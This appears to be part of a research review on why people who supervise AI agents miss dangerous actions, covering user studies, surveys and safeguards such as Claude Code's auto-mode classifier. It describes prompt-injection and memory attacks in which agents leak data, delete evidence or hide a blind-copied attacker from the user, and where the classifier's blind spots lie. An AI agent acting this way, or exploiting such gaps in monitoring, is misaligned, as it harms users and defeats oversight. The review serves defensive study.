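People avoided more deceptive designs when they supervised Operator than when they worked alone, but they reported seeing fewer. When asked whether the last task had involved deceptive design, they answered "no" 66% of the time after supervising and 59% of the time after working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, since supervisors seemed to concentrate on the path Operator took and miss the rest of the page.

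The difference is small, about 12 more "no" answers out of 176 if everyone answered after every task, and chance could easily produce it. Supervisors may also have had less to notice. Someone who shops alone has to choose between products and might wonder why one of them has a countdown, while a supervisor sees Operator pick another product and move on.

The interviews are better evidence that attention narrowed. Four participants said they had looked only at the product Operator selected and missed emotional language or claims of scarcity attached to other products. Two inspected only the browser tab Operator opened. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The researchers also sorted the reasons supervisors had avoided traps, and in 17 instances the person hadn't noticed the trap because of the recording's pace or the limited view.

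People watching a recording can't scroll down or open another tab, so they may have missed things because Operator never displayed them. Strictly speaking, tunnelling means overlooking information that is available. The researchers didn't track participants' eyes, and their results can't distinguish the two causes. A person watching a real agent's browser often has the same restricted view, though, unless they take over.

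The display also split participants' attention between two panels, one showing Operator's written plan and the other showing the web page. Eight participants described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions that went by quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest product but wasn't sure. Trying to work out the agent's reasoning leaves less time to examine the page.

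When Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was about to do. Each participant had only eight such tasks, so this doesn't show how they would respond after many more requests.

### Which actions would narrow attention hide?

None of these experiments compared different kinds of dangerous agent action, so any ranking has to be inferred.

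Reviewers will probably miss covert changes and scope violations most, because these often happen outside the work they are following. Suppose an agent is repairing a login page and also edits a startup file or reads a folder of access keys. The reviewer wants to know whether the login works. The startup file is like the marginal objects in the photographs, which nobody mentioned and took the longest to check. A difficult repair would presumably make such actions even easier to miss, just as the harder counting task made people more likely to miss the gorilla.

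The evidence on disclosure is more direct but harder to interpret. The five traps that supervisors most often failed to avoid all involved giving away personal data. But people who worked alone did worse on those five overall, so supervising an agent can't be the main reason the traps are hard to avoid. The results fit the earlier finding that people miss disclosures that look like a normal part of the task.

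People often notice overtly destructive actions soon afterward because missing files interrupt the work, but by then it is too late to prevent the damage. They could still miss a deletion command as it passes in a fast-moving log, just as half of the viewers missed a gorilla thumping its chest. They are less likely to miss it at a permission prompt, where the command is usually the main thing on the screen.

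Paying attention can help a person notice the code a command runs only if that code is visible somewhere. The browser game's log showed the script behind `npm run analyze`, but some players may have missed it because they were concentrating on the command.

The ranking may also change with what the reviewer is looking for. In the basketball experiment, 58% of people counting passes by the team in black noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those watching the team in white. By analogy, a reviewer following an agent's file edits might notice an unexpected edit more readily than an unexpected upload, while one watching its network traffic might notice the upload more readily. Either reviewer would still have to recognise that the action was dangerous.

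## Do expertise and concern about risk improve detection?

Studies so far have found little evidence that experts catch more dangerous actions, even though recognising one takes some knowledge, or that people who worry about agents look harder for them. However, these studies measured expertise and worry rather crudely.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) secretly compromised AI agents and had 303 people use them for everyday and professional tasks. Each person did three of the nine tasks on a platform called HAT-Lab. Participants checked the agent's work but did not approve individual commands. Most knew the technology well. About half used language models every day, 39% had technical jobs, and 89% had at least a bachelor's degree.

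The attacks targeted three things an agent depends on:

- What the agent perceives (five tasks). In one, a job applicant's CV contains an invisible layer of text that makes the agent exaggerate the applicant's qualifications.
- What it remembers (three tasks). In one, an agent arranges a health appointment, then mentions the user's recent heart surgery in a flight booking.
- What it does with its tools (one task). The description of a ride service tells the agent to add $10 to a competitor's fare.

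Participants later said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in each task.

| Task | What the agent did wrong | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spelled "University" as "Universität" | 6.3% |
| Write a medical report | Inflated a patient's depression score | 7.3% |
| Choose a ride | Added $10 to one company's fare | 7.9% |
| Deal with email | Sent personal information to an attacker and deleted the evidence | 9.3% |
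| Answer a question from web sources | Stopped searching and invented citations | 9.8% |
| Judge a job candidate's code | Followed a misleading comment in the code | 9.1% of technical workers, 13.5% of others |
| Add a package to a project | Recommended a malicious package with a deceptive name | 0.0% of technical workers, 8.1% of others |

Most of these figures come from a group in which about 60 people did each task, so the difference between 6.3% and 9.8% amounts to only about two people.

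Some of the errors were much easier to see than others. The German spelling was visible in the letter, and participants could presumably have checked the depression score by adding up the patient's answers. The inflated fare looked normal unless they checked it elsewhere, and the email agent deleted the messages that would have exposed it. But people missed the visible errors about as often as the hidden ones, so lack of evidence can't be the main reason for the low detection rates. Most participants probably weren't looking for this kind of problem.

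### Noticing something and identifying the attack

Li and colleagues report two headline figures, 8.6% and 2.7%. Both come from the group that saw only a general warning at the start. The first counts anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed something odd. The second counts only those who also described correctly how the attack worked. (In a few places, the paper calls the 2.7% a perception rate too.)

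The paper presents 8.6% as a share of participants, but its tables suggest it is a share of tasks. 183 people did 549 tasks, noticed something in 47 of them, and identified the attack in about 15. Across all the groups, including those with stronger warnings, 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed something in at least one task.

The true detection rate probably lies between the two figures. The higher figure includes people who had a vague doubt about something unrelated to the attack. The lower figure is too strict, because someone who corrects "Universität" has caught the error, even if they don't know about the hidden text that caused it.

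Every task contained an attack, so the study has no false-alarm rate. If people also answered "yes" or "unsure" after a hypothetical 5% of tasks without an attack, their sensitivity (d′) would be only about 0.3.

### Did people know which tasks were risky?

Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of these attacks. Li and colleagues call this an "awareness-action gap", meaning that people recognise the risk but don't act more safely.

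The ratings don't really support this. In the paper's sample questionnaire, the severity question explains the attack before asking how serious such a problem would be in real life. Someone who had just learned that an agent had exaggerated a patient's depression would naturally call it serious, even if they hadn't had the danger in mind while writing the report.

The paper also reports that people noticed more attacks in the tasks they rated as more severe. This could mean that higher stakes make people a little more careful, or that people rated problems as more serious once they had spotted them. People noticed few attacks even when the stakes were high.

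### Six ways to miss a compromised agent

Li and colleagues drew six patterns from participants' behaviour and comments:

- In task-focused tunnelling, people concentrate on finishing the task and have no attention left for security.
- In partial verification, they check the first few results and trust the rest if those look right.
- In utility override, they accept a security risk because the agent is so useful.
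- In transparency preference, they take a security warning as a sign that the system is well made.
- In algorithmic adherence, they assume that an agent that performs well is also safe, and leave the judgement to it.
- In vigilance degradation, they check less after good experiences.

Technical knowledge alone wouldn't prevent any of these. A programmer who checks only the first three results will miss an error in the fourth, even one they would easily have recognised. In utility override, the person may notice the risk and still accept it.

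Li and colleagues argue that the patterns reinforce one another, with people finding the agent useful, then checking it less, and finally handing over their judgement entirely. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly a few comments from people who had spent less than half an hour on the tasks. The researchers didn't follow anyone through the whole sequence.

### Did technical experts do worse?

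With only the general warning, technical professionals noticed something in 6.8% of their tasks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. Their rate was also three to four percentage points lower in the two groups with stronger warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox", but they don't report a significance test. If technical background made no difference, chance would produce an overall gap at least this large about one time in six.

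The comparison is also a poor test of expertise. The paper calls the technical group "domain professionals", but its size, 119, exactly matches the number of participants with IT and technical jobs. A programmer therefore counts as an expert even when the task is choosing a taxi. The 24 healthcare workers apparently count as general users, even if they were writing the medical report.

The two coding tasks are more relevant. None of the technical workers noticed the malicious package, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but assume the agent worked in a trustworthy way. For example, an experienced developer might check that the installation instructions are correct without asking where the agent found the package. This explanation is reasonable, but only about a third of the participants would have done these tasks, so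 the difference may be due to a handful of people.

Detection differed more clearly by education. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. But the researchers gave the medical and coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so highly educated participants may have faced different attacks.

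The results are at least evidence against the idea that technical workers are reliably good at detecting risky actions. Other research suggests that expertise helps people work with agents in general. Anthropic found in its Claude Code data that people who knew the subject of a task succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. But people can recover from an error after it has become obvious, so this finding doesn't show that expertise helps them notice hidden ones.

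Experts may also follow an agent without realising how much it has influenced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work with a coding agent that argued for one of two reasonable methods, chosen at random. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, but only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their decisions. Because both methods were reasonable, following the agent wasn't a failure of detection. But the result suggests that asking experts why they approved something may not reveal how much they relied on the agent.

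### Does a sceptical attitude help?

Li and colleagues attribute successful detection to a "security mindset", a habit of healthy scepticism and active questioning. People who said they had relied on their own judgement noticed something in 19.6% of tasks. Li and colleagues report this as a 39.5% improvement, but their baseline is all participants, including this group. The rate among everyone else was about 10.8%, so those who relied on their own judgement noticed something nearly twice as often.

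The direction of causation is uncertain, though. Participants reported what they had relied on after the task, in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything odd. Someone who had spotted a strange result would probably say they had used their own judgement, even if they had trusted the AI at the start. The same problem affects two of the paper's strongest predictors of detection, low trust during the task and a sense that the output was inconsistent with expectations. Participants who reported either one had a detection rate of over 23%, compared with about 7% for other participants, but noticing an error would itself lower trust and make the output seem inconsistent.

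Attitudes measured before the tasks are better evidence, and they predicted much less:

| Before the tasks | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| Lower confidence in spotting AI problems | 8.9% |
| Higher confidence | 8.0% |
| Checked AI output less often | 8.2% |
| Checked AI output more often | 8.3% |
| Lower trust in AI | 8.2% |
| Higher trust in AI | 8.3% |
| Had heard of or experienced AI problems, or wasn't sure | 9.5% |
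| Had not | 5.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Another analysis in the paper compares the 85 people who noticed something at least once with the 218 who never did. Those who noticed something had started with slightly less trust (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), so the evidence on trust is mixed. Previous knowledge of AI problems was associated with better detection in both analyses, but people who had it still missed about nine in ten attacks.

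### What developers fear and what they approve

*From Delegation to Action Approval* examines worry among developers who use coding agents. The researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions, many because they were completed suspiciously fast, which left 203 responses from August and September 2026. Developers who reviewed code carefully were about as likely as others to approve actions without close review.

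Many of the respondents were very or extremely concerned about agents:

| Concern | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| Leaking personal data | 68% |
| Leaking secrets such as passwords | 68% |
| Excessive permissions | 64% |
| Insecure code | 64% |
| Unsafe commands | 62% |

Survey respondents also reported how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%. The other five types included destructive or privileged commands and changes to production systems. Overall, 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type.

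Developers' habits partly match their fears. They fear leaked secrets and look most closely when an agent asks to read secrets, but least closely at the connections through which secrets would leave. That may be reasonable, since most of these connections are harmless, but a single harmful one is enough for a leak.

Developers who were more concerned about risk didn't make more use of safeguards, such as restricting what agents can reach. They were more likely to have some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before writing a request. Perhaps this is because a developer can remove those details once, at the start, whereas careful approval takes effort at every prompt.

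Developers also seem to watch mainly for problems other than risky actions. When asked why they step in while an agent works, 65% said because it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% said because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings are presumably much more common, so the gap doesn't mean developers ignore danger. But they get far more practice at noticing an agent's misunderstandings than its unsafe actions.

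### Why would people who know about incidents check less?

Of the developers surveyed, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Among these developers, 103 of 147 (70%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 20 of the 46 (43%) who knew of none.

The survey reports this as an odds ratio. The odds of often approving without close review were 103 to 44 among developers who knew of an incident and 20 to 26 among the rest, a ratio of about 3. Adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how the researchers had recruited them, lowers the ratio to 2.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.32 to 5.78. If 43% of developers who knew of no incident often approved this way, that interval corresponds to about 50% to 82% of those who did know of one.

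It would be a mistake to conclude that learning about incidents makes people careless. Heavy use of agents could lead to both. As an invented example, suppose that awareness has no effect on approval:

| | Know of an incident | Often approve without close review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heavy users | 90% | 75% |
| 100 light users | 50% | 35% |

In the whole group, 61% of those who know of an incident would often approve without close review, compared with 42% of those who don't. The gap appears only because most people who don't know of an incident are light users.

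The survey's adjustment should remove some of this effect, but probably not all of it, because two developers who have both used agents daily for a year may answer very different numbers of prompts, such as three a day and 300. Causation could also run the other way, since a developer who approves actions without looking is more likely to have an incident to report. Or people who are frank about problems they have seen may also be frank about their own shortcuts.

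Experienced users may also pay less attention to prompts because they watch the agent's output and interrupt when something looks wrong, though the paper offers this only as a hypothesis to test. Watching the output could work when an agent has misunderstood its task, but users would often notice a leak too late to stop it.

All of this evidence comes from developers describing what they do, and none of it measures how many risky actions they catch. A quick glance may be enough to spot an obvious danger.

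However, knowing about incidents isn't enough to make people check carefully. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt someone or disrupt operations, also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production systems, or access to secrets and personal data. This is also only an association, but inspecting diffs predicted careful approval better than general worry did.

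### Which knowledge should help with which kind of action?

"Expertise" covers several kinds of knowledge, and each should help with different actions:

| Kind of action | Knowledge that should help | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly destructive | What common commands do | The browser game, which gives no results by expertise |
| Covert change | What a correct result looks like, and which flaws attackers exploit | Code reviewers found a famous flaw much more often than an obscure one |
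| Exfiltration | Which data is sensitive and who controls the destination | HAT-Lab's email task, without separate results for experts |
| Hidden code execution | How tools find and run code, and the names of genuine packages | HAT-Lab's package task, where technical workers did no better than others |
| Scope violation | What the user asked for and what each permission allows | No direct comparison |

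Technical skill should matter most for detecting hidden code, since someone who doesn't know how `npm run` works has no reason to look for the script it runs. The person who set the task may be better at spotting scope violations than a security engineer who joins halfway through, because the engineer knows what a credentials file contains but not whether the agent needs it. Detecting exfiltration often requires both technical knowledge and knowledge of the organisation. A new employee may understand what an upload command does but not know that the customer list is confidential.

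Knowledge helps only if people use it. Many of the code reviewers who did better when asked to focus on security must already have known enough to find the flaws. The technical workers in HAT-Lab may also have had the skill to question a package but been focused on finishing the task.

None of these studies tested whether specific knowledge helps people detect specific risky actions by agents. Comparing experts with novices wouldn't show this, because the two groups also differ in habits, confidence and how much they use agents. A better experiment would be to teach a random half of a group of developers how package scripts work, then show everyone a mixture of dangerous and harmless commands. If developers miss dangerous `npm run` commands because they lack this knowledge, the training should help them tell those commands from safe ones but make little difference to how often they catch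 `cat ~/.aws/credentials`.

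## Which changes to what the reviewer is shown raise detection?

Changing what reviewers see can also test why they miss dangerous actions. If they lack information, showing them what a command does should help. If they have the information but don't look at it, a warning that interrupts them should help more. If they miss dangers because dangers are rare, they should do better when something else handles most of the harmless requests. Researchers have tried all three changes, but often on AI models or simulated reviewers instead of people.

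### Reorganising the agent's log

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make mistakes easier to find in an agent's long record of its work. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a browser agent's plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

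Participants in the first study used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and the answer was wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts. In six of those 10, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer.

In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct, with the help of one of three summaries:

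| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to supporting screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of the task's requirements, plus the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The checklist did best, but each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry them out incorrectly, and the flowchart drew the most attention to the steps.

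For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. New participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old, a difference the researchers don't consider meaningful.

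The new interface didn't help participants catch more errors. The reported averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. That small gain came entirely from the right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one.

When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, though the difference could be due to chance. When they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. That difference is based on 11 misses with each interface and is barely statistically significant.

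A better-organised display can't correct a false report, and the check marks may have contributed to the false confidence by making the report more convincing. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark.

### Warnings that interrupt

In their experiment where people worked with secretly compromised agents, Li and colleagues also compared three warnings. The warnings address inattention, since users can check the same evidence with or without them.

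| Warning | Tasks in which people noticed something odd |
|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| A dialog that stopped the user when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 24% of the people who got the single notice said they had seen it. Li and colleagues conclude that effective warnings should interrupt the user, but the reminder didn't interrupt anyone and still produced most of the improvement. The dialog added another five points, or about nine tasks out of 180, which could easily be chance.

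The reminder appeared beside every response, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong. It may have made people look harder, or it may only have made them more willing to answer "unsure" when asked whether anything was odd. We can't tell which without a false-alarm rate. The evidence for the dialog is somewhat better, because people correctly described the attack in 17.2% of tasks with the dialog, compared with 2.7% with the single notice. But in three quarters of the tasks with the dialog, people reported nothing odd.

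The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes. According to the text, random assignment produced three groups of about 100, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60 people. The percentages for individual tasks fit the numbers in the tables. If the researchers didn't analyse the groups they had randomly assigned, differences between the people in each group may explain part of the result.

Warnings also reassured some people. Among participants who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or the dialog more often said their trust in agents had grown. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The high ratings for the version with the dialog came mainly from the people it had failed to help, who rated the experience 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed something. Li and colleagues, however, treat the high ratings as a sign that users valued the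 interruption.

### The cost of checking

The dialog helped much more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | Single notice | Dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from web sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Choose a ride | 7.9% | 15% |
| Deal with email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to how much effort checking takes. A person can quickly reread a letter or look up a citation, but the inflated fare and the email leak left little on the screen to check, even for someone who took the warning seriously.

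This explanation fits the earlier finding that extra vigilance doesn't help much when the evidence is out of sight. But the explanation isn't firmly established, because only about 20 people did each task with the dialog and the researchers didn't measure how long a check took. In the email task, the only one that involves exfiltration, the improvement was about one person.

### Showing what a command does to files

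A reviewer who can't tell what `cargo build` will do might be able to judge a list of the files it changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a system that produces such a list. It works in the filesystem, the part of the computer that handles all reading and writing of files, so it records the changes a command makes however the command is worded.

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS puts any changes in a separate staging area and leaves the original files alone.
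2. The agent sees which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. At the end, the user reviews the staged changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files.

YoloFS can also stop a command from reading a sensitive file until the user agrees. This matters for leaks, because discarding a staged change can't bring back data that a command has already sent.

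This should help most with hidden code and with destructive commands that don't look destructive. In the photo-sorting example, the reviewer wouldn't have to predict whether `mv $f $year` would move each photo into a folder or overwrite the previous one, because a list of effects would show which had happened.

The researchers tested YoloFS on the same 11 tasks with hidden damage that had defeated Claude Code's ordinary safeguards. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, so it remained staged for the user. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded equally often with and without YoloFS (99%), but needed less user input with it.

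These results show that seeing effects helps agents correct themselves, but not how often people would reject the damage in the remaining three tasks. That damage may be the hardest to recognise, because the agent saw the same changes and accepted them. For a user, checking a long list of staged files at the end of a session is also much like reviewing finished code, where people often miss things.

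### Approving the action itself

If a compromised agent writes the description that the user approves, it can leave out the dangerous part. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent sends the email but also blind-copies an attacker, and it tells the user only about the boss, so even a user who reads the description carefully has no reason to object.

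One proposed design borrows a rule from European payment law, under which the code that authorises a payment must be tied to the amount and the payee. A separate program, which the agent can't access, converts the requested action into a fixed record that includes every recipient and amount. It shows the user an approval card built from that record, with the agent's own explanation marked as untrusted. The user approves with a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on their phone, and the program carries out only the recorded action.

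The last step prevents a different failure, in which a person approves one action and the system runs another. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents. In four of the eight where they could measure this, the action could be changed after approval. Preventing such changes doesn't help people notice dangers, but without it a correct decision may not control what the system runs.

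The card itself made a large difference in their tests:

| Approver | Agent's description | Card built from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated approver that compares the card with the task | Attacks succeeded 54% of the time | 3% |
| 15 language models | Caught 30% of attacks | 98% |

The language models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

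These approvers were all simulated and designed to compare the card with the task, which a tired developer may not do. So the results show that the card contains enough information to catch the attacks, but not that people would use it. An agent that flooded a simulated person with requests still succeeded 45–60% of the time. Asking for approval on a second device gave no measurable advantage over a trustworthy card on the same computer.

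The approach is suited to catching exfiltration and scope violations when the danger is in a stated detail, such as the recipient or amount. It would probably help less with `npm run analyze`, unless the program also read the script that command runs.

### Leaving people fewer prompts

Automatic screening addresses rarity and fatigue by taking most decisions away from the reviewer. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

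The classifier doesn't see everything the agent does. As Anthropic described the system at its launch, actions fall into three groups:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without review, as do actions that the user has approved in advance through narrow rules.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because developers can inspect them later through version control.
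- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

For that last group, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and tool results because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier judges the action against the request, as a human reviewer would have to do to recognise a scope violation.

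This also helps with some hidden code. If the agent writes a script and runs it later, the classifier can look back at the script, however many steps have passed. But it presumably wouldn't see a malicious script that was already in the project, since file contents reach the agent as tool results.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower check reconsiders what the filter flagged.

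| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly raises the system's threshold for blocking an action. Calculated from the first two columns, the criterion (c) rises from about −0.1 to 0.85, and sensitivity (d′) rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. The sensitivity estimate is rough because the harmless and overeager actions came from different collections. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

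Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, so a set of 100,000 actions contains 100 dangerous ones. At the error rates for both stages together, the classifier would block 83 of those, along with about 400 harmless actions. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about 480 requests, and one in six would be dangerous, which should make careful reading far more worthwhile. Only about one in 5,900 of the actions that got through would be dangerous, so someone checking the finished work would find dangerous actions even rarer than they would be without the classifier.

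People review few of the blocked actions because Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code returns to ordinary prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic hasn't reported whether people judge these remaining prompts better.

Yan's study of a simulated assistant included a small test of whether people catch more overreach when they see fewer prompts. Participants who judged all 18 actions approved 40% of the overreach. Those who judged only ten approved 46%, even though overreach made up 70% of the requests they saw, compared with 39% for the first group. Fewer prompts didn't help, but overreach was common for both groups, so we can't infer much from this about people who have stopped expecting danger.

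### Vague requests and unchecked edits

In April 2026, Ji and colleagues tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for work on software infrastructure. The user's goal was clear, but the request left open which items the agent could touch, how much it could affect or how risky the work was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers judged each against a predefined answer.

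Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project and never reached the classifier. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, for tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files or resources. When the usual command wasn't available, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state. These edits could have the same effect as the command, but without a shell command for the classifier to review.

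The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it had almost no ability to tell them apart. A different threshold wouldn't have solved this.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's much lower miss rates, since Ji and colleagues chose cases where the limits of the task were unclear, but people struggle with these cases too. Using a classifier avoids reviewer fatigue, but it still requires information about what the user would have allowed.

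Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, mostly against leaks and lost work. It added checks on git commands, and the classifier can no longer approve exfiltration, so users who want to send such data have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. When Apollo Research retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

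In another test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% succeeded without it.

None of these changes directly addresses edits inside the project. *Shall We Approve?* tested a version from autumn 2026 and reports that file operations already allowed in the working folder still skip the classifier.

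### Remedies for each kind of action

Only some of these remedies have evidence from human reviewers:

| Kind of action | Tested with people | Tested only on agents, models or simulated reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly destructive | None separately | Staged file changes, automatic screening |
| Covert change | Asking code reviewers to look for security flaws, which helped a lot | Staged file changes |
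| Exfiltration | A dialog in the email task, with little or no effect | Cards that show the real recipient, automatic screening |
| Hidden code execution | None | Lists of the files a command changed |
| Scope violation | Fewer prompts, which didn't help | Written limits on the task, automatic screening |

Covert changes have the best-supported remedy for human reviewers, but only when the change is a security flaw and the reviewer is reading code. The remedies for hidden code and scope violations are still only proposals. A list of the command's effects might work well for hidden code, since it would show what the command leaves out. Scope violations are harder to address, because no display can show a limit that the user never stated. Showing the original request beside each prompt would at least mean reviewers don't have to remember it, and would be easy to test.

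Mitchell and colleagues propose broader support, including adding pauses at important moments, providing displays that help returning users catch up, and rotating reviewers before they tire. These proposals could help with every kind of action, but they are based on older research about automation, and the paper doesn't test them on people supervising agents.
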